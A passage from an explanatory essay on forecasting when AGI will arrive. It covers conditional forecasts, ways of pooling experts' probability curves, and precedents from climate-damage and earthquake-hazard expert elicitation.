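P(V ≥ 0.5) ≤ 0.23/0.5 = 46%.

The institute corrected the report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. That expectation is compatible with any probability from 0% to 46% that a majority will choose it. The 2026 AGI question avoids this problem by asking directly for the chance that a majority will agree.

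The scenario question also had no option for progress slower than its "slow" scenario, in which AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Panellists who expected less than this could choose "slow" as the closest match, but the results would not show how much less they expected.

### Conditional on arriving at all

LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying the two probabilities removes the condition:

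P(AGI by year t) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year t, given AGI before 2100).

The unconditional chance for 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, which is halfway between the panel's 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. The unconditional median is therefore in the late 2050s.

The result is approximate because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three panellists give AGI before 2100 a chance of 95%, 80% and 50%, and, if it does arrive before 2100, they give arrival by 2050 a chance of 70%, 30% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' unconditional chances of AGI by 2050 are about 67%, 24% and 25%, with a median of 25%. With other answers, the product of the medians could be too low instead. The exact calculation multiplies each person's two answers before taking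 the median.

An earlier cut-off can make a forecaster's timeline look much shorter. Group L gives a 66% chance of arrival within 30 years. If its members assume arrival within that period, their median is about 13 years instead of 20. A reader who missed that assumption would no longer place them in the long-timeline group.

### Conditional on no slowdown

The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project are also conditional on nobody substantially and deliberately slowing AI development. The group had previously been unclear about this, and some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be no such slowdown. In 2026 they agreed to forecast how quickly AI could arrive if development went as fast as was technically feasible, which they considered more informative than accounting for every possible level of slowdown. This forecast is also more useful to a government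 deciding whether to slow AI down, since a forecast that accounted for possible slowdowns would already include a guess about the government's decision.

An all-in forecast averages over both possibilities:

P(arrival by t) = P(slowdown) × P(arrival by t, given slowdown) + P(no slowdown) × P(arrival by t, given no slowdown).

Suppose two people agree that there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, and that AGI has a 70% chance of arriving within three years without one and a 20% chance with one. Their overall probability is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 55%. If one reports the 70% that assumes no slowdown and the other reports the overall 55%, they will seem to disagree by 15 percentage points. Averaging the two figures gives 62.5%, which doesn't match their shared estimate of either probability.

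Correcting the AI Futures Project's forecasts for deliberate slowdowns may make a fairly small difference. Oscar estimated the correction in December 2026, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, had forecast how long deliberate slowdowns might delay this milestone, with an average delay of about eight months and a median of about four. Oscar adjusted the AI Futures Project's August curves to fit its November forecasts, then added a delay drawn at random from the panel's pooled forecast. This made the median dates seven to nine months later.

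This calculation assumes a slowdown is equally likely on every timeline, which is doubtful. The Swift forecasters split evenly on the chance that governments would cause at least a month's delay, with four putting it at 25–30% and four at 55–70%. The lower group tended to expect AI sooner. Oscar also thinks longer timelines would, on balance, make slowdowns more likely by giving governments more time to act. If so, a better correction would move the early part of the curve less and the late part more.

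### Comparing the two ends of the range

These questions differ in most of the details that could affect a date:

| Forecast | Work covered | Standard | Cost limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than people | No major disruption to science |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than people | None stated |
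| LEAP, main definition | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional, on 90% of tasks | Up to five times human cost | Arrival before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues, top-expert AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts | None stated | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

Putting the LEAP and AI Futures Project forecasts on the same basis does not bring them much closer. Allowing for slowdowns makes the AI Futures Project's medians less than a year later, while removing LEAP's condition moves its median from 2050 to the late 2050s, so the gap grows. The requirement to succeed in every occupation may have made LEAP's dates later. If it lengthened the wait by a factor of 3.5, the ratio between occupations and tasks among researchers who gave years, then LEAP's unconditional median without it would still be about nine years away, compared with a few years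 at most for the AI Futures Project. Some of the remaining gap could be due to news, because the LEAP survey closed six months before the November update, but the rest is hard to explain by wording.

To compare any two forecasts:

1. Write out both milestones, including the work covered, the standard, any cost limit and whether the system must be on sale. If reaching one guarantees reaching the other, it cannot come first.
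2. Check whether each forecast is about the event or about people agreeing that it has happened.
3. Find the conditions and put both forecasts on the same basis. For a cut-off date, multiply by the chance of arrival before it. For a slowdown, average over the cases with and without one.
4. Compare probabilities for the same calendar year, and note when each forecaster answered.
5. Check whether the forecasters gave years or probabilities. If they used different formats, a factor of two between their medians may not be real disagreement.

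## How can several timelines be combined into one?

A pooling rule turns several forecasters' curves into a single curve. Some rules average the forecasters' probabilities, while others average their odds or their dates. For a split crowd, the choice matters a lot. With half the weight on Group S and half on Group L, the chance of arrival within five years ranges from 20% to 39%:

| Forecast | Chance within 5 years | Median (years) | 80% interval (years) |
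|---|---|---|---|
| Group S alone | 70% | 3 | 0.8 to 10.8 |
| Group L alone | 8% | 20 | 5.6 to 72 |
| Linear pool | 39% | 7.7 | 1.3 to 47 |
| Logarithmic pool of the full curves | 33% | 7.7 | 2.2 to 28 |
| Geometric mean of odds, one date at a time | 31% | 7.7 | 2.4 to 25 |
| Quantile averaging in log years | 33% | 7.7 | 2.2 to 28 |
| Quantile averaging in years | 20% | 11.5 | 3.2 to 41 |

### Averaging probabilities

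The linear pool is a weighted average of the forecasters' cumulative curves:

F(t) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(t),

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. For five years, this is half of 70% plus half of 8%, or 39%. It is still the most common rule, though *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) lists several alternatives that statisticians now use.

The linear pool suits someone who thinks one of the forecasters is right but doesn't know which. Suppose a planner will learn tomorrow which group to trust, and considers the two equally likely. Tomorrow the planner's probability will be either 70% or 8%, so today it should be the average, 39%. With any other number, the planner would expect to change their mind in a known direction. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a similar case, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and a reader who knows nothing about the subject can't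 tell which to trust. The linear pool gives 5.5%.

This rule treats the disagreement between the groups as uncertainty, so the pooled curve has the full variance of 1.90 in log years. The late end of its 80% interval is 37 times the early end, compared with 13 times for either group alone.

Pooling also guarantees a score at least as good as the groups' average score under a large family of scoring rules, as Krüger (2024) shows in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*. One of these rules is the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. If AI arrives within five years, Group S scores 0.093 and Group L 0.841, an average of 0.467, while the pool scores 0.373. If it does not, the groups average 0.245 and the pool scores 0.151. In both cases the pool's score is 0.094 lower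 than the groups' average, which is the square of half the distance between their probabilities, but one of the groups still scores better than the pool.

### Why an average of good forecasts is too cautious

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of different, calibrated probability forecasts is never calibrated itself. The average is underconfident, with probabilities too close to the middle.

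Suppose two forecasters start at 50% on some event. Each then sees an independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time, so each says either 80% or 20%, and both are calibrated. When both say 80%, the linear pool, which averages their forecasts, is also 80%. But each clue multiplies the odds by 4, so together they make the odds 16 to 1, and the event happens 94% of the time. The average is too low because it reflects the strength of only one clue.

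The same authors extended the result to full curves. In Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), *Combining Predictive Distributions*, the proof uses the probability that each forecaster had given to arrival by the date when the event actually happened. Call this Zᵢ. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's Zᵢ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. The linear pool's value is the average of the individual values,

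Z = Σ wᵢZᵢ.

An average of quantities that aren't perfectly correlated varies less than the quantities do. The variance of Z is therefore below 1/12, and outcomes fall near the middle of the pooled curve too often. An 80% interval from the pool would usually contain more than 80% of outcomes. Krüger adds that how underconfident the pool is depends on how much the forecasters disagree.

The theorem is of limited use for AI timelines, because nobody knows whether either group is calibrated. If forecasters are overconfident, the extra width from pooling can correct their error. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites theoretical and empirical evidence that a linear pool can be better calibrated than the individuals in it when they tend to be overconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pooling has worked so well in practice.

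The theorem's assumption also fits some disagreements better than others. Two forecasters who make perfect use of the same information can't disagree, so if both use their information well, they must have had different information. But if Groups S and L read the same papers and drew different conclusions, at least one of them is making a mistake, and an average wider than either curve may be reasonable.

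### Averaging odds

The logarithmic pool multiplies the forecasters' curves instead of adding them. With f for the curve that gives the chance of arrival at each date, it is

f(t) = c · Π fᵢ(t)^wᵢ,

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a yes-or-no event, this becomes the geometric mean of odds:

o = Π oᵢ^wᵢ, where oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ).

For arrival within five years, Group S's odds are 2.28 and Group L's are 0.090. The square root of their product gives combined odds of 0.454, or a probability of 31%.

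The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive to extreme probabilities than the linear pool is. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10%, and 0.1% with 10%. From the first pair to the second, the linear pool falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the person who said 0.1% had strong evidence, but a drawback if that person was careless about small probabilities.

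For Groups S and L, the logarithmic pool of the full curves is a lognormal curve centred on √(3 × 20) = 7.7 years. It has the same standard deviation as each group's curve, so its width does not reflect their disagreement. It also gives a 34% chance of arrival between 5 and 12 years from now, a middle range to which each group and the linear pool give only 22%. This is because multiplying the curves favours dates that both groups find somewhat plausible over dates that one group finds likely and the other nearly rules out.

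The main theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool is its consistency under shared evidence, a property called external Bayesianity. Suppose new evidence comes in, and the forecasters agree on its likelihood L(t), which is how probable the evidence would be for each possible arrival date. Each forecaster multiplies their own curve by L(t) and rescales it. Pooling the new curves gives

Π [fᵢ(t)L(t)]^wᵢ = L(t) · Π fᵢ(t)^wᵢ,

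before rescaling, because the weights add up to 1. This is also what someone would get by pooling first and updating the pooled curve afterwards. Christian Genest showed in 1984 that, under fairly general conditions, only weighted geometric averages have this property.

A linear pool with fixed weights can give different results depending on whether forecasts are combined before or after they are updated. Suppose five years pass without AGI. Group S now gives a 63% chance that AGI will arrive in the following five years, and Group L gives 18%, so an equal average of their updated forecasts is 40%. If an observer had instead pooled the forecasts at the start and then updated the pooled curve, the chance would be 29%. The logarithmic pool gives 40% in either order.

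It is debatable whether this counts against the linear pool. Group S had given a 30% chance of five years without AGI, and Group L had given 92%, so an observer who was unsure which group to trust should now trust Group L more. Updating the linear pool does this automatically, by moving the weight on Group S from 50% to 25%. The logarithmic pool keeps the weights at 50% each, so it doesn't use the evidence about which group is more reliable. External Bayesianity is therefore more attractive when the forecasters' views are complementary than when they conflict and one group is probably wrong.

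The logarithmic pool can also give inconsistent results, because they depend on whether the future is divided into many dates or just "before" and "after". In the table, pooling the full curves gives a 33% chance of arrival within five years, while pooling only the answers to "will it arrive within five years?" gives 31%. The linear pool gives 39% either way.

Averaging probabilities and taking the geometric mean of odds both give different results if someone first converts the forecasts into yearly rates. A 70% chance over five years is equivalent to a steady 21% a year, and an 8% chance to 1.7% a year. Averaging the yearly chances and compounding the result over five years gives 46%, while averaging the five-year chances directly gives 39%. The geometric mean of odds gives 28% from the yearly chances and 31% from the five-year chances. It's best to pool whole probability curves, or the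 forecasts for the exact period that matters to the decision.

The two rules also correspond to different ways of scoring forecasts. Compared with picking a forecaster at random, the linear pool gives the largest guaranteed improvement in the Brier score. The logarithmic pool does the same for the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 0.01% gets a much worse logarithmic score than one who gave it 1%, but nearly the same Brier score. So someone who cares about the difference between very small probabilities has some reason to prefer the logarithmic pool.

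### Averaging dates

Quantile averaging works horizontally. It takes the date that each forecaster gives for a certain probability, averages the dates, and repeats this for every probability:

F⁻¹(q) = Σ wᵢFᵢ⁻¹(q),

where F⁻¹(q) is the date at which the cumulative curve reaches q. The pooled median is the average of the medians, the pooled 10% date is the average of the 10% dates, and so on. This is what people do when they average a list of median forecasts.

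Averaging the dates from Groups S and L gives a median of 11.5 years, a 10% date of 3.2 years and a 90% date of 41 years. The median is later than under the other rules because a plain average of years gives long waits more influence. Averaging the logarithms of the years instead gives a median of 7.7 years. People seldom say which scale they used.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, compared quantile averaging with the linear pool. They proved that the two pooled curves have the same mean and that the quantile average always has a lower variance. For Groups S and L, the mean is 19 years under both rules if we average in plain years. When they tested the rules on professional forecasts of growth and inflation, the quantile average did better whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident.

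Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, reached the opposite conclusion using a different set of forecasts. In 49 studies, experts had estimated quantities in their own fields, including some whose true values the researchers knew. Cooke tested whether the true values fell within each pooled forecast's ranges about as often as they should. Quantile averaging produced ranges that were too narrow. It failed the test at the usual 5% significance level in 28 of the 49 studies, while the equally weighted linear pool failed in 2.

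This is because the width of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasters are. If Group L's median moved from 20 years to 200, quantile averaging in log years would give a median of 24 years and an 80% interval of about 7 to 88 years, with the late end still 13 times the early end. The linear pool's interval would widen to between 1.3 and about 460 years.

The two studies are compatible if their rules suit different groups of forecasters. Professional economists forecast the same few quantities every quarter and see each other's numbers, so a lot of their disagreement could be noise. Cooke's experts were often overconfident, and only 26% would have passed the same 5% test individually. When experts are overconfident, a rule that discards their disagreement removes one of the few signs that they might be wrong.

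Quantile averaging in log years and the logarithmic pool give the same curve for Groups S and L, but only because both groups are equally uncertain. Suppose Group S kept its median of 3 years but became more confident, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. Quantile averaging would keep the pooled median at 7.7 years. The linear pool's median would fall to 5.6 years and the logarithmic pool's to 4.4. For bell curves with means mᵢ and variances σᵢ², the centre of the logarithmic pool is

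m = Σ(wᵢmᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(wᵢ/σᵢ²),

so halving a group's standard deviation gives its mean four times as much influence. This makes sense if the confidence is justified. If it isn't, the most overconfident group has the most power over the result.

### Taking the median

One can combine timelines by taking either the forecasters' median probability for each date or their median date for each probability. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora and colleagues, 2013) shows that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions. It also shows that for independent, well-calibrated experts, the median is better calibrated than the linear pool.

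The median protects against a few wild answers. If one forecaster in a hundred gives a date a million years from now, the median hardly moves. Using the median implicitly assumes that the forecasters in the middle are the most trustworthy, and that which side of them the others fall on matters but not how far away they are.

This rule works badly when a crowd is split, because there may be nobody in the middle. If Group S has 51 members and Group L has 49, the pooled curve is Group S's curve, with a 70% chance of arrival within five years. If two people move from Group S to Group L, the chance falls to 8%. With exactly 50 in each group, the usual convention is to average the two middle values. Averaging probabilities then gives the linear pool, while averaging dates gives the quantile average, so the two approaches no longer produce the same curve.

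### Pushing the result towards 0% or 100%

In the example with two clues, both forecasters said 80% and the right answer was 94%. The geometric mean of odds would also have given 80%, because all of these rules give 80% when both forecasts are 80%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* makes the general point that if forecasters make accurate use of different information, a rule whose answer always falls between the lowest and highest forecast can't use all of that information. The paper gives the example of two analysts who follow local news, one in Russia and one in the United States.

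Extremizing is a correction for this. It multiplies the average log odds by a factor a greater than 1:

ln o = a · Σ wᵢ ln oᵢ.

With a = 2, the two forecasts of 80% combine to 94%. If n forecasters start at 50% and then see entirely separate evidence, the right factor is n. If they have all seen the same evidence and interpret it correctly, the right factor is 1, because the other forecasters add no information.

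Real forecasters are somewhere in between. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived a factor of about 1.73 for large groups, using a worst-case analysis that assumes each extra forecast adds less information than the one before. Their correction also moves the forecast away from the forecasters' shared starting point, which need not be 50%. With starting odds of b, the formula becomes

ln o = ln b + a · (Σ wᵢ ln oᵢ − ln b).

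It is hard to say what the starting probability of AGI within five years should be. If it is 50%, a factor of 1.73 reduces the geometric mean of odds for Groups S and L from 31% to 20%. For the full curve, raising the logarithmic pool to the power of 1.73 narrows its 80% interval from 2.2–28 years to 2.9–21 years. This result is stranger, because the groups together would be more certain of the date than either was alone, even though their medians differ by a factor of almost seven.

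### Choosing a rule when nobody can check the result

Statisticians usually choose a pooling rule by testing it on past forecasts. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) uses linear pools to combine forecasts of the waiting time until an event, the same kind of forecast as an AI timeline. The pools' weights normally come from past pairs of forecasts and observations. The beta-transformed linear pool, which Ranjan and Gneiting proposed to correct the linear pool's underconfidence, also needs past results to set its parameters, and no such results exist for AGI.

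*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar problem in epidemic forecasting, where decisions often have to be made before the data arrive. It recommends choosing a rule based on why the forecasts differ. If the forecasts represent different ways the world might work, the linear pool is appropriate, because the differences reflect real uncertainty. If they are noisy estimates of one underlying distribution, quantile averaging is better, because the differences are errors that should cancel out.

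One study used simulated epidemics to compare two ways of combining forecasts, quantile averaging and the linear pool. Its four models used different assumptions about how fast a disease spreads and, in one version of the experiment, about whether immunity wears off. If immunity wears off, the disease can persist and infect people again; otherwise the epidemic ends after one wave. Quantile averaging produced a forecast that peaked between these two outcomes, at a number of cases that neither theory predicted. The linear pool kept a peak near each outcome and scored better on 84% of the simulated results.

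For the peak number of weekly cases, immunity hardly mattered, and the models differed mainly in their estimates of how fast the disease spread. When the true rate was the average of the models' rates, quantile averaging scored better on 71% of the results.

The disagreement between short and long timelines seems closer to the dispute about immunity. One important question is whether AI that automates AI research will set off rapid, self-reinforcing progress. If it does, AGI could arrive within a few years, and if not, it may take decades. Averaging those possibilities into a confident forecast of eight years would give a date that neither side expects. Within each group, people who agree on how progress works may still give somewhat different dates because they estimate the same numbers differently. Howerton and colleagues note that a set of predictions may need one rule for combining those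 within each subset and another for combining the subsets. For timelines, that would mean averaging dates within each group and then averaging probabilities between the groups.

### What the choice does to the researcher survey

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey shows how much these choices matter with real answers. The original analysis used a linear pool and kept tasks and occupations separate. Adamczewski combined the two questions and took the median:

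| Question | Pooling rule | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations | Linear pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, equally weighted | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The last row differs from the others in both the question and the rule. Adamczewski also fitted more flexible curves to the answers, but this made little difference. We can roughly separate the effects of the question and the rule by calculating a linear pool of both questions. With equal weights, this pool is the average of the first two curves. Linear interpolation between the published points suggests it would reach 20% in about 2037 and 50% in about 2080. In 2110 the two curves are at 80% and 50%, so the pool would be at 65% and would reach 80% some time later.

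Merging the questions therefore accounts for most of the change in the 50% date, from 2047 to the 2070s. Switching to the median then moves that date by only a few years, but it makes the 20% date about a decade later and moves the 80% date from after 2110 to 2103.

Adamczewski found that the median starts below the linear pool and later overtakes it for every milestone in the comparison, including single occupations such as truck driver and surgeon. In the early years, a minority who give high probabilities pull up the average, and in later years a minority who still expect a long wait hold it down. The median doesn't depend on how extreme these minorities are, so its curve is steeper and makes the forecast look more confident.

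Averaging the answers did not give a useful estimate. For a 50% chance of automating every occupation, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people gave enormous numbers. For tasks, the median was 20 years and the mean was 1,310.

The geometric mean of odds failed for a different reason. It multiplies everyone's odds together, and a probability of 0% has odds of 0, so a single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability 0%. A single answer of 100% has infinite odds and makes the result 100%. If the crowd gives both answers, the result is undefined. Answers of 0% were common. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance of automating every occupation within ten years was exactly 0%.

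Fitting curves to the answers made the problem worse, because for nearly every year many of the curves were so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounded them to exactly 0 or 1. The rounding was also uneven, since computers can store a number as small as 10⁻¹⁸ but round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to 1. A very confident "yes" therefore became a certainty, while an equally confident "no" did not.

One way around this is to limit how extreme an answer can be, for example by raising anything below 1% to 1% and lowering anything above 99% to 99%. But the result depends heavily on the limit. If 99 people say 50% and one says 0%, replacing the 0% with one in a million gives a pooled probability of 47%, while replacing it with 1% gives 49%. The differences are much larger in a survey where many people answer near 0% or 100%. Adamczewski found that the linear pool roughly matched a geometric mean of odds with limits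 at about 10% and 90%. Those limits are severe, given that the survey asked half of the respondents for their 10% and 90% dates.

Adamczewski chose the median mainly because it gives the same answer whether applied to dates or to probabilities, and had "very low" confidence that it improved on the linear pool. So the 2073 figure does not correct an error in the earlier analysis. The linear pool suits a reader who wants to know what a randomly chosen researcher's forecast implies, while the median suits one who wants a typical researcher's view.

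### How the rules did on resolved questions

Satopää and colleagues (2014) tested pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions that 1,300 people had answered in a forecasting tournament. The geometric mean of odds beat both the linear pool and the median, and extremizing improved it further. The best extremizing factor was between 1.2 and 3.9. In an earlier experiment, Seaver (1978) had 11 groups of four people answer trivia questions and found little difference between the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds. The individual probabilities were between 5% and 95%, a range where the two rules usually give similar results.

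Metaculus provides a larger test. On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, the rules had the following average logarithmic scores, with lower scores being better:

| Rule | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.439 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.418 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.410 | 0.370 |
| Linear pool, extremized | 0.399 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized | 0.391 | 0.350 |

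The geometric mean of odds performs better in both columns, but the weights matter more than the pooling rule. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the linear pool's score by 0.047, while keeping equal weights and switching to the geometric mean of odds improved it by 0.029.

The geometric mean of odds may do better largely because it produces more extreme probabilities, which helps when a crowd is underconfident. Extremizing both rules shrinks the gap between them from 0.022 to 0.005 in the right-hand column. The extremizing factors, about 1.5 to 1.6, were chosen after the results were known. On a slightly smaller set of questions, a factor of 2.5 made the recency-weighted geometric mean of odds worse than no extremizing. Metaculus users were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a factor that fits the old questions could be too large for new ones.

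These tests are good evidence for using the geometric mean of odds on ordinary forecasting questions, but much weaker evidence for using it on a crowd like Groups S and L. When individual probabilities are between 10% and 90%, the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds typically differ by no more than three percentage points, so the average score over hundreds of questions is weak evidence of how the methods perform on the rare questions where forecasters are far apart. The tests also cover yes-or-no questions, most of which closed within a few years, rather than whole probability curves that stretch over decades.

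Tournament participants also answer many questions, see the results and can learn from their mistakes, which makes it more reasonable to take a forecast of 1% at face value. Nobody has had that feedback on AGI. The success of extremizing also depends on forecasters knowing different things, but members of the two groups have mostly seen the same benchmark results and trends in computing power, and much of the agreement within each group may come from shared sources.

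If the groups disagree because each has a different theory of how AI progress works, the linear pool's 39% is the better five-year estimate, because it reflects uncertainty about which theory is right. If they have similar theories but separate pieces of evidence, something closer to 31% is more defensible. These estimates differ by eight percentage points, much less than the 62 points between the groups.

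## When should the groups' forecasts be reported separately instead of averaged?

The linear pool of Groups S and L gives a 39% chance of AGI within five years, but every forecaster gives either 70% or 8%. Someone who sees only the 39% can't distinguish this crowd from one whose members all give 39%. The difference matters because learning which group is right would move the split crowd's forecast a long way. Climate researchers and earthquake engineers faced the same problem in the 1990s and handled it differently.

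### Arguments for and against a single figure

Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many expert surveys on climate and energy, generally prefers to show the range of expert opinion without combining it. Morgan argues in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a 2014 talk, that if experts use very different models of the science, the combined distribution "may not adequately represent anyone's judgment". Morgan also chooses experts to cover all the major views in a field, not to be a representative sample, so the number of panel members who hold a view depends on the organiser's choices and is little evidence of whether the view is right.

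David Keith had already taken this position in his 1996 paper *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgements?*, which Roughgarden and Schneider (1999) cite in *Climate Change Policy* for the view that analysts should present groups separately when the groups seem to hold different paradigms. An equally weighted average treats the share of experts who believe a theory as the chance that the theory is true, but hiring and funding can change that share without making the theory any more likely.

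Morgan's firmest advice is never to combine experts' distributions before putting them into a non-linear model, where equal changes in an input can have unequal effects on the result. For example, suppose a five-year research programme is useful only if it finishes before AGI arrives. The chance that it finishes in time is 30% on Group S's forecast and 92% on Group L's, an average of 61%. Averaging the two groups' medians instead gives 11.5 years, which would make the programme appear to have plenty of time.

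This advice is stricter than necessary when only one quantity is uncertain, because running the full linear pool through a model then gives the same result as running each forecast separately and averaging the results. But with several uncertain inputs, pooling each one separately can pair one expert's estimate of chip supply with another's estimate of how much AI speeds up research, a combination neither expert would accept.

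The main reply to Keith and Morgan is that a planner still needs one set of probabilities to make a decision. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the chance of AGI within five years is above 30%. Group S would take it and Group L wouldn't. A planner who trusts both groups to some extent would take it if they gave Group S more than about 35% of the weight. A planner who refuses to choose a weight still has to decide whether to take the precaution.

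This is a good reason for decision-makers to choose weights, but whoever publishes the forecasts doesn't have to choose for them. Readers need both groups' forecasts to calculate an average with their own weights, and they can't recover those forecasts from a published average.

### Climate damage

For *Expert opinion on climate change*, Nordhaus (1994) interviewed 19 natural and social scientists about the economic effects of global warming. Eighteen of them gave figures for a scenario with 3°C of warming by 2090, and their median estimates of the loss ranged from zero to 21% of world output. These estimates averaged 13.0% among natural scientists, 6.6% among environmental economists and 1.5% among the rest, who were mostly mainstream economists.

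The experts seem to have disagreed partly about which kinds of damage would matter. Roughgarden and Schneider, who published the individual answers, found that people who expected large losses tended to put more of them outside the standard national accounts. These include deaths and species extinctions, which are hard to price.

The average for the whole group depends heavily on how the experts are weighted:

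| Method | Average loss from 3°C of warming |
|---|---|
| Drop the three highest and three lowest answers | 1.8% |
| Give every respondent equal weight | 3.6% |
| Give each of the three disciplines equal weight | 7.0% |

Nordhaus used the first method in a later analysis. It was meant to limit the influence of extreme answers, but Roughgarden and Schneider point out that it excluded every natural scientist.

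The choice also affected the recommended carbon tax. Nordhaus's model of the climate and economy, DICE, originally used a loss of 1.33% at 3°C, which gave a best tax of about $5 per ton in 1995. With the natural scientists' median estimates, the best tax was about six times as high. Roughgarden and Schneider then pooled all 18 experts' full distributions and ran the model 1,000 times with damage estimates drawn from the pool. The resulting taxes averaged $40, and one run in twenty gave more than about $193.

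Only about a third of the increase from $5 to $40 came from the experts' higher average estimate of damage. The rest arose because, in the model, very high damage raised the best tax much more than very low damage reduced it. Using the average damage estimate alone would therefore have given a tax of roughly $17.

Roughgarden and Schneider knew of Keith's objection but pooled the experts because some disciplines had only a few members. They also showed the disciplines' damage curves separately and warned against treating the pooled distribution as a consensus. The small numbers were a serious problem because separate group averages can make a few individuals look like a school of thought. Matching the published averages to the individual answers suggests that only two natural scientists gave figures, with medians of 5% and 21%. The three environmental economists gave 1.5%, 1.9% and 16.3%,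 so one person accounts for most of the gap between their group's average and the mainstream economists'.

The scenario runs to 2090, so no outcome has settled the dispute, but economists' views on policy seem to have changed. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) surveyed 738 economists, who widely agreed that the benefits of reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century would probably justify the costs. That target is much more aggressive than the policy based on the original DICE model. The survey does not show that the natural scientists were right about damage, because the economists were also optimistic about the cost of clean technology.

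### Earthquake hazard

In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the nuclear regulator, and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, each estimated earthquake hazard at nuclear power plants in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Both studies produced hazard curves, which show the yearly chance that shaking will exceed a given strength. At most sites, the two studies' mean curves differed substantially, but their median curves were much closer.

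The studies' sponsors and the Department of Energy set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better method. Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so experts can reasonably interpret the limited evidence in different ways. But the committee concluded that differences between hazard studies came more from how analysts collected and combined expert opinion than from the earth science (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*).

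A single extreme answer can dominate a mean. Suppose nine experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is still 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 11 times as high. In one past study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the standard scale would occur throughout a large region of the country. Equal weighting would give that expert a fifth of the weight on a panel of five. If only one in a hundred qualified experts would take the claim seriously, the committee's method would allow a weight closer to 1%.

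The SSHAC procedure asks experts to evaluate all the defensible models instead of arguing for one. In its most elaborate form, it works as follows:

1. Supporters of each model explain it to a panel, and the panel members question them and compare the evidence.
2. Each panel member assigns weights to the models.
3. Each member then estimates how the wider community of informed experts would weight them after seeing the same evidence.
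4. An integrator, who may be one person or a small team, combines these judgements and takes responsibility for the result.

Analysts can put the weights into a logic tree. Each fork is a disputed question, such as the size of the largest earthquake a fault can produce, and each branch is a possible answer with its own weight. Each path through the tree is a combination of answers with its own hazard curve, and multiplying the weights along the path gives the weight of that curve. Engineers can average the weighted curves to get one hazard estimate and can also see which disputes affect it most.

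The integrator may weight the panel members equally only if they are equally credible, rely on each other's data and models to a similar extent, and fairly represent the wider community. If fixed weights seem artificial, the integrator may draw a combined curve by judgement, but must publish it with the individual curves and the arguments behind them.

In the committee's workshops, experts disagreed about which single model of ground shaking to use. But when they assigned weights to all the models, their weights were very similar. Much of their apparent disagreement had come from having to pick one model.

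Later experience shows that the procedure is usable, but not that its hazard estimates are accurate. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, reviewed several applications, including studies of earthquakes and volcanoes at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada. They note that the guidelines provide no way to measure whether a study has captured the views of the informed community. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission later published practical guidance on the procedure, and Ake, Munson and colleagues updated that guidance. A National Academies review panel expected the cost of the full version to limit its use to major critical facilities.

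The method would be harder to apply to AGI timelines. Earthquake specialists can roughly agree on who belongs to their technical community, but AI researchers, economists and superforecasters could each claim to be the informed community. An integrator's choice among them could move the result by decades.

### A rule for separate reporting

The two cases suggest reporting groups separately if any of these conditions holds:

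- The groups have different causal models.
- The groups' forecasts would lead to different decisions.
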